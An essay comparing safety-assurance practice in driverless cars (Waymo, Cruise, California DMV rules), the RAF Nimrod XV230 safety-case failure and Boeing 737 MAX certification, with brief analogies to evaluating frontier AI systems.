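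The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between districts. It also raises the human figure for minor injuries, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

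The result for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but even nine would have been an 84% reduction. The count could rise because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report.

### Objections to the comparison

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore can't show how the cars would do on a snowy mountain road, and Waymo agrees that the results include no appreciable snow. Within a city, the benchmark adjusts for place but not time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

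The average human driver is also a low standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change current road danger, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

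Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software. A new version could be worse than earlier ones without changing the total much, so the record is better evidence for the company's process for approving releases than for any single release. This problem would be worse for developers of frontier AI, because consecutive models can differ far more than consecutive versions of Waymo's software do.

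These objections limit how far anyone can extend the result to other roads, future software or deaths, but none comes close to explaining an 82% or 95% difference on the streets where Waymo operates.

### Faults that the crash rate misses

A car can behave dangerously many times before it injures anyone. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because they could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December, after the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations even though the company had tried to fix the problem. NHTSA opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

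The crash rate also leaves out most of the disruption from stationary cars. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo later updated its software to handle such blackouts better.

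As of June 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Waymo's record on the road probably helps explain why it kept its permits despite its failures, since regulators could weigh each failure against millions of miles of evidence. But Waymo and Cruise are hard to compare. Cruise's car severely injured a pedestrian, and Cruise had already agreed with the DMV in August 2023 to halve its fleet, after its cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. Nobody knows what the DMV would have done if Cruise had told it on the first morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, or if Waymo had concealed something similar.

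### What California now requires

Under rules that took effect in April 2026, a company must submit a "comprehensive description" of a safety case when it applies to test or deploy driverless cars. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury". The last phrase fits what the Cruise car did. The description must cover five areas:

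- functional safety, meaning protection against faults in the equipment
- the safety of the intended function, since a car can be dangerous even when nothing has broken
- AI safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The safety case must also address 14 subjects, including maintenance, remote assistance, misuse by passengers, and how the company investigates incidents and shares information with outsiders such as the DMV.

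California's DMV must be satisfied that the risk is not unreasonable before issuing a deployment permit, and it may consult outside experts. The company describes its evidence but does not have to submit all of it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and lengthy, and that no single standard covers driverless systems. The DMV therefore lets companies choose their standards and explain how they applied them.

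California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must also drive at least 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for ordinary cars. That is far too little to measure injuries. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, a driver would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time, so a clean record over that distance does little to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. When the DMV first decides on a permit, it still has to rely mainly on the company's safety argument.

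The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven kinds of change that need new approval, such as operating in a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Ordinary software updates are not on the list. This avoids a backlog of applications, but it leaves companies to judge whether an update is safe.

Someone at a company must sign each plan or report under penalty of perjury, and the DMV may suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information. For lesser problems, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours. In 2023, its only formal measures were suspending or revoking the permit. The DMV also used to learn about cars stuck in traffic from the news and social media, but companies must now report them.

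### How UL 4600 would have someone check the case

One standard a company can choose is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for driving performance and no minimum number of test miles. It lists subjects and common mistakes that the developer must consider, or justify leaving out if they do not apply.

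An assessor independent of the developers then checks whether the case covers the required subjects, whether the argument is coherent and whether the evidence supports it. The assessor may work for the same company as the developers, and would then be less independent than a regulator. California allows the DMV to bring in outside experts, while UL 4600 requires independent assessment.

UL 4600 also requires the company to keep checking its claims after release, using safety performance indicators. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars always stop for school buses. A suitable indicator would be the number of times a car illegally passes a school bus. If the number is above the limit, the claim is false, and the company must correct the car or the safety case even if no child has been hurt.

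### Why road deaths can be counted

Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and around 40,000 of them die in crashes, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet twice as safe would have had about two, a difference that chance could easily produce. At the human rate, it would take 8 billion miles to produce 100 deaths. That is about 30 times what Waymo has driven, but a larger fleet could cover it in a few years.

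In the meantime, researchers can count injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Decades of crash records show how minor, serious and fatal crashes are related, so fewer serious injuries are a good, though imperfect, reason to expect fewer deaths. Waiting for enough data on deaths would also mean more people die if the cars are safer. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

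The limit on AI catastrophes that Buhl and colleagues proposed is too low to check by waiting for such a record. Airliner makers face the same difficulty with very rare failures. AI developers also have no equivalent of human drivers to compare their systems with, and nobody knows the ratio of minor AI incidents to catastrophes.

Judging safety from crash statistics also assumes that failures are largely independent. Human drivers usually make mistakes independently, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, as Waymo's did when the traffic lights went out. Millions of miles of ordinary driving had provided little evidence of how the fleet would behave in a blackout. Copies of an AI model also share their faults, so a million uneventful conversations are weaker evidence of safety than a million independent trials would be.

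## The Nimrod aircraft

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. XV230, which in October 1969 became the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. By then the Ministry of Defence had a completed safety case for the fleet. The aircraft's manufacturer had written two of the safety case's three phases, and a second company had signed off that work as independent adviser.

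Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, published his inquiry's findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concludes in the executive summary, which a training firm republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The inquiry also recorded in detail how people came to approve the actual safety case, which was false.

### The fire

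Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the crew received a fire warning eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled in mid-air. They declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and the pilot of another aircraft then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. The crew could not have controlled the fire because it broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

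Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. Engineers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a cooling unit with its own hot ducting in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

Investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is fair as to the source of the fuel, since Haddon-Cave thought a leaking coupling was also possible, but it is a poor defence of the safety case because every explanation he considered viable involved the same hot ducting.

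### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000.

| Organisation | Role | Main failures, according to Haddon-Cave |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Rushed the work, left many hazards unassessed and did not tell its customer how many |
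| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Customer, and author of the third phase | Put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Never clarified its role, and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports |

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. For many of them, it only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducting, was both open and unclassified. BAE had therefore identified this danger but failed to assess it properly.

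At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job and they could sign. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting and asked no intelligent questions at any of them. Cruise also left out bad news when it briefed officials, but the Nimrod project team could have found the missing information in reports it had paid for, while California's DMV had to wait for the full video.

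The team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that someone had made a mistake during the hazard assessment. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he believed the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if his team had known in 2004 what it knew by the inquest.

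Hardly anyone consulted the people who flew and repaired the aircraft about its safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, no one at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped draw it up, and very few people there knew it existed.

### The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed this before the safety case was written had little reason to expect to learn anything from it, so they treated it as paperwork.

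Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence about this hazard than they supposed. The aircraft did not have the permanent refuelling equipment for about the first twenty years, and from the late 1990s the RAF used the ageing fleet much more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The Nimrod's record therefore combined several versions of the aircraft and several ways of using it, just as Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software.

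In 1998, an airworthiness review warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave quotes the notes of a meeting at which officials dismissed the review as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Another warning came in November 2004, when a hot duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still unfinished.

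The same chapter describes the pressure on the project team, which had to help the ministry's logistics organisation meet its target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. The team was also supporting operations in two wars and keeping old aircraft in service because their replacements were late. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him. Refusing to sign would probably have meant more work and expense, and signing must have seemed harmless to anyone who thought the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports his view that Baber seemed keener on "trumpeting" the first safety review of an old aircraft than on checking that it was correct.

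Rae and Alexander (2017) describe in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* how such a belief can make safety work useless. They call an activity "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. When an analysis gives a worrying result, people who already believe the system is safe tend to conclude that the analysis is wrong rather than that the system is dangerous. The Nimrod was not one of their four case studies, but their account suggests how BAE's staff could have looked at hundreds of pages of unfinished analysis without alarm. If they believed the aircraft was safe anyway, they could have seen an unclassified hazard as only a gap in the paperwork.

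### Paper safety and auditing as ritual

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The phrase fits the Nimrod because the ministry obtained a large document but the hot ducting stayed as it was. He found similar problems in other military safety cases. Some were long partly to justify consultants' invoices, and some consultants had never visited the type of aircraft or equipment they were writing about. The phrase does not explain why experienced people were satisfied with the outcome.

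Michael Power, a professor of accounting, offered an explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the rapid spread of auditing in Britain. The quality of an organisation's work is often hard to judge, so auditors tend to examine its systems for controlling that work, such as its procedures and records. They can then give a favourable verdict without learning much about the work. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people whether or not they detect anything.

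Some of this fits the Nimrod. An independent adviser's signature looked like an expert check, although the adviser had not read the reports. Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of military safety cases generally examined the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same criticism to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

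However, Power was mainly describing auditors who follow a procedure but learn too little from it. On the Nimrod, people didn't follow the procedure. QinetiQ broke the relevant regulations when it signed, and the project team departed from its own safety plan and failed to appoint a proper independent auditor. Someone who knew nothing about aircraft could have counted the open hazards and sent the reports back, so even a superficial audit might have exposed the unfinished work. But it would not have shown whether "Tolerable" was the right rating for a fire hazard.

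### Normalisation of deviance

In her study of the *Challenger* disaster, Vaughan called the engineers' gradual acceptance of damaged seals the "normalisation of deviance". The design of the shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for this damage. When hot gas damaged a seal, engineers investigated, found a margin of safety and classified the risk as acceptable. They then used that decision as the starting point for judging later, worse damage.

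NASA repeated the pattern with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. The tank was originally required to shed no debris, but Rae and Alexander describe how reviewers nevertheless cleared one flight after another. Before one of the last of these flights, a report estimated a 99% chance that a particular piece of foam would stay attached, which left a 1% chance of losing it. After the disaster, investigators estimated the chance of losing it at 10%.

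Haddon-Cave applied Vaughan's phrase to the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The aircraft had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm, and in later years managers did not monitor whether leaks were becoming more common. The comparison is convincing here because repeated leaks without a disaster made leaking seem like an ordinary maintenance problem.

Vaughan's account explains much less about the safety case. The engineers she studied examined the damaged seals and wrote down their reasons for accepting the risk, and she emphasised that they were following NASA's rules. BAE did not properly assess H73, and its customer and adviser broke rules that would have made them look at it. If the fuel came from an overflow during refuelling, as Haddon-Cave thought most likely, the familiar leaks did not start the fire, though they may still have made people less worried about loose fuel near a hot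 duct.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is the problem. She wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were urging the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Her main argument is about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret other evidence in its favour. In the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* (Leveson), she argues that engineers who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, and can always find some. She would rather they look for ways the system could become dangerous.

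In the mailing-list post *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argues that reviewers, who ought to correct the author's bias, have the same bias themselves. They may also lack the knowledge to challenge an argument, because each developer can choose its own methods and no official can be an expert in all of them. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer. Staffing is also an obstacle. Britain and Norway had roughly one offshore inspector per installation, while the United States had about 60 for 3,500.

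The Nimrod episode supports only part of this argument. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway is the kind of starting point Leveson warns about, and it may have influenced the team that rated H73 "Tolerable". But her theory predicts that even honest, diligent people will write and approve bad safety cases. Haddon-Cave found incomplete work, concealment and reviewers who did not read what they were signing, so the episode can't show whether a reviewer who had read the reports would have been too biased or too ignorant to object.

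Leveson also overstates Haddon-Cave's verdict when she writes that the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. He held particular people and organisations responsible, called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, and recommended that the ministry keep them.

### The defenders' reply

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson relied too heavily on one bad example. He calls the Nimrod "a seriously flawed safety case model". He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, but says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes make a regulator challenge every case rigorously. The Nimrod safety case had no comparable outside challenger. The project team was the customer, a co-author and one of the signatories.

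John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, identified another departure from good practice. They thought it counterproductive, for an old aircraft, to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written decades earlier. The people writing the case should instead look for present hazards, check whether the precautions are adequate and decide where to spend money first. On this view, BAE and the ministry misused the method, so their failure is weak evidence of what it can do.

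This defence has limits, because no failure could ever count against safety cases if their supporters dismissed every bad one as a misuse of the method. Haddon-Cave found faults similar to the Nimrod's in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases. Several years earlier, Cullen had heard about excessive bureaucracy, dependence on consultants and superficial audits on the railways. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, consider confirmation bias a credible objection.

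But similar failures occur without safety cases. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose mishandled meat caused an outbreak of disease. Food businesses must analyse their hazards and identify where they can control them. This butcher's plan contained false statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool, and the inspectors missed them. Changing the kind of document is unlikely to help if nobody reads it critically.

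Leveson prefers to prescribe more of what developers must do. She cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without using safety cases. Wilkinson replies that detailed rules can cover those submarines because one organisation runs them and they come in only a few classes, whereas offshore installations differ greatly. Neither side has a controlled comparison that would settle the matter.

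### Haddon-Cave's risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. Greenblatt's later proposal that AI developers write risk reports rests on a similar hope. Haddon-Cave also recommended changes to the work itself:

- The ministry should bring the cases in-house and stop outsourcing them to industry.
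- The people who operate and maintain an aircraft should have a major role in writing its case.
- Each aircraft type should have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.

Haddon-Cave defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation" that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. This is more modest than a claim that the aircraft is safe, but its author would still be trying to confirm something favourable, so Leveson's objection would apply. Involving maintenance crews would probably do more good, since they have their own knowledge of leaks and worn parts, and their friends fly in the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the risk case, which could have left the regulator judging its own work.

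The ministry created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010, and Haddon-Cave praised the ministry's quick and thorough response to his recommendations. But the ministry kept the name "safety case". Its manual for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, still explains how to build one from claims, arguments and evidence, and has a chapter on common pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod.

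The ministry's reasons for rejecting the new name are unclear, but one plausible reason is the difficulty of changing a term that engineers, contractors and other British regulators already used. Rae and Alexander thought that Haddon-Cave had ignored the confusion a new label would cause, although they agreed with him that wording can affect whether people look for danger or only for reassurance. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also kept the term, and added the Nimrod's shortcomings to the guide its inspectors use to assess safety cases.

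## Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners have an excellent safety record, but no manufacturer can prove by testing that a new one will match it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants failures that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and it has to decide whether to approve a design before the aircraft carries passengers. The manufacturer applies for this approval, called a type certificate. The analyses and test reports in the application do much the same job as a safety case, though nobody calls the application one. Other countries' regulators generally relied on the FAA's judgement until March 2019, when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

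### Three billion hours

If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). At a rate of one failure per billion hours, the probability of running for three billion hours without a failure is e^(−3), or about 5%. Testers who see no failure in that time can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per billion hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Testers need about 3N hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one failure per N hours.

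For a single aircraft, three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and longer if anything failed. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, use the same model of failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and point out that testers can rarely afford to run more than ten copies of such a system. They also ask whether it would help to fix each bug as it appeared. Common faults show up early, which leaves the rare ones still to be found. Extrapolating from experiments on six programs, they estimate that testers would have to remove 23 bugs from one of them to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

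Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how confident a failure-free test should make an observer. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to its surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another billion is about one in a million. Anyone much more confident than this must have had some of that confidence before the test.

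A company's good record could justify such confidence only up to a point. On similar assumptions, after n successes in n projects, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, even if the new project resembled the old ones. Engineers also cannot simply install two systems and multiply their failure rates, because experiments with separately written programs showed that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

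Regulators knew about these limits. The aviation industry's software guidelines acknowledged that no available method could estimate the probability of remaining errors with enough confidence. They therefore set no numerical requirement and recommended good practice and documentation. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior British aviation official, admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. British nuclear guidelines were stricter. Assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection as well.

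### Judging the engineers

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that when the FAA can't check a claim, it decides whether to accept it by judging the people who build the aircraft instead of the aircraft. In his view, this turns a technical question into a social one. He quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who wrote that since engineers can't measure how well they have done, "we instead look at 'how hard we tried'".

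Even a test that looks simple requires expert judgement. To check that an engine can survive hitting birds, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so engineers have to agree on where that is. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots, roughly that of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics preferred 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier to pass, because the fan blade would cut off a lighter slice of it, but the Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. Firing more birds at 200 knots would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the test resembles the worst collision in service.

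The people best able to make such judgements work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore deputises some of them to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf, an arrangement that dates from the 1920s. They typically have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturer pays them. Unlike embedded reviewers at AI companies, who would be outsiders given access, they are insiders acting for the regulator.

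Delegation grew as aircraft became more complex. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of deputised engineers for each member of the FAA's certification staff rose from about 3 to 11. In 1993, congressional auditors estimated that these engineers did 90% to 95% of the regulatory work. The FAA had delegated almost all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer because its own staff did not know the system well enough to specify the tests.

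Critics saw a conflict of interest. The usual reply in official reviews was that a manufacturer wants safe aircraft as much as the regulator does, since crashes ruin sales. The DC-10's history supports this argument. After a series of accidents, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer may stake its survival on launching a new aircraft on time, and an engineer who helped design a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. He still thinks the FAA had no real alternative. Through constant contact with the industry, it could learn which engineers were trusted by their colleagues, and it would probably notice if important people had serious doubts about a design.

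### Designs that change slowly

The FAA's predictions of reliability have turned out very well, which trust alone would not explain. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that these predictions depend much less on tests and calculations than the official procedure implies. Regulators look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new model to be about as reliable.

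This works because manufacturers change airliners slowly and investigate failures thoroughly. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators traced the cause to cracks at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had failed to predict. Later airliners have rounded windows. A lesson this specific is useful only while new aircraft resemble old ones.

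Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing, new alloys and unusual landing gear. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but it made only about 50,000 flights, so its accident rate was at least ten times that of conventional airliners. Downer concludes that success with airliners is no reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record.

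### The certainty trough

The regulator's distance from the work may also affect how much it trusts the results. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that uncertainty is high among those who produce the evidence, low among those who are committed to the technology but don't do the testing, and high again among outsiders who distrust it or favour a rival. He called the dip in uncertainty among the middle group the "certainty trough". The missile engineers knew what their tests assumed, and some privately doubted that the results would hold in a war, while a programme manager might see only the accuracy figure.

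MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on interviews, not a measurement, but it suggests that delegation should help by putting the regulator in touch with people who know a test's weaknesses. That benefit disappears if those people don't share their doubts with the regulator.

### How MCAS won approval

The MAX was the twelfth version of the 737, which had been in service since the 1960s. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate (House Transportation Committee, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020), which was easier than certifying a new design. The new engines were too large for the usual position under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward (Ford School, *Boeing 737 Max*). In some conditions this made the nose pitch up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the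 nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

How carefully a manufacturer has to analyse such software depends on how bad a failure could be. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to failures that the manufacturer classifies as "catastrophic", while the looser limit for "major" failures is one in 100,000 hours. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The strictest safety requirement therefore never applied to MCAS, the software that caused both crashes. Boeing let MCAS act on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

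During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase but key certification engineers did not.

In 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities published its review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote its finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". An FAA engineer could have read each document carefully without seeing what the software could do to the aircraft. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals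 for certifying it. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees doing work the FAA had delegated to them.

According to the 2020 congressional report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* adds that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots.

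The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", but other sources support its main findings. The international panel also found that Boeing had communicated important design changes poorly, according to DW. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

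### Two crashes and the loss of acceptance

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing at first blamed the airline's pilot training, according to Advisor Perspectives' *When Accountants Design Aircraft* (2022). The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

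China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, reports that Chinese officials said they had acted because the FAA had not. The European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage showed similarities between the crashes.

The first regulators to ground the 737 MAX disagreed with the FAA about what to do while the evidence was incomplete, though they understood MCAS no better than it did. The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had a common cause before it would ground the aircraft. China and the EU thought two similar crashes of a new model were reason enough to ground it until someone showed it was safe. The order in which they acted fits MacKenzie's sketch, since the agency that had certified the aircraft was among the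 last to doubt it. But China was also developing a rival airliner and was in a trade dispute with the United States, so its speed is not clear evidence of better judgement.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time the nose rose too far, and never to overpower the pilots. Pilots had to train for MCAS failures in a simulator. Steve Dickson, the FAA's head and a former airline pilot, had flown the modified aircraft. The agency also took back from Boeing the job of inspecting each new MAX before delivery.

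Foreign regulators no longer relied on the FAA's judgment. The EU's aviation agency did its own review, asked for further work on the sensors and approved the aircraft in January 2021. China did not approve it until that December. Most of the technical faults were fairly simple to fix, and much of the delay came from regulators checking work that they would previously have accepted from the FAA.

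### Whether the MAX counts against Downer

The limits of testing did not cause these crashes. External aircraft sensors are known to fail, an engineer had asked about this exact failure, and a test pilot had shown how dangerous it could be, so finding the fault did not require three billion hours of testing. Downer makes a similar distinction in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. He uses "rational accidents" for failures that arise from reasonable beliefs that tests could not be expected to correct, but attributes the MAX crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings" and a decline in Boeing's engineering culture.

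The number of changes to the 737 was a poor guide to the danger of the MAX, because one small addition, MCAS, let one sensor's reading force the nose down. The MAX did to some extent change faster than its record could justify, since the 737's decades of service included no flights with MCAS, and Downer notes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". But the MAX was a cautious design compared with Concorde, and Boeing needed MCAS partly because it had kept so much of the old aircraft, including the low frame that left no room for the new engines. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that can't bear it. They thought a series of small improvements could build trust only if the interactions between the parts remained simple and well understood.

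The case is stronger evidence against what Downer wrote about trust in 2009. He expected the FAA to hear about serious doubts through its contacts with engineers, and on the MAX it did not. This may be partly because the FAA no longer chose its deputised engineers individually. From 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation to select and manage them, so it relied on the company's judgement about which engineers to trust.

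The argument from shared interests also failed. Sterman and Quinn (2023) report in *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* that Boeing had lost 1,043 MAX orders by the end of October 2020. The crashes hurt business as much as the official reviews had predicted, but fear of such losses did not make Boeing fix MCAS in time. That fear has little effect on managers who consider a crash very unlikely and a missed deadline quite likely.

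Downer's account explains well why the FAA trusted Boeing, but it is less useful for deciding when a regulator should trust a manufacturer. Unless someone can say in advance how much change is too much, his supporters could credit slow change whenever a new version is safe and blame haste whenever one crashes. Defenders of safety cases had a similar problem with the Nimrod.

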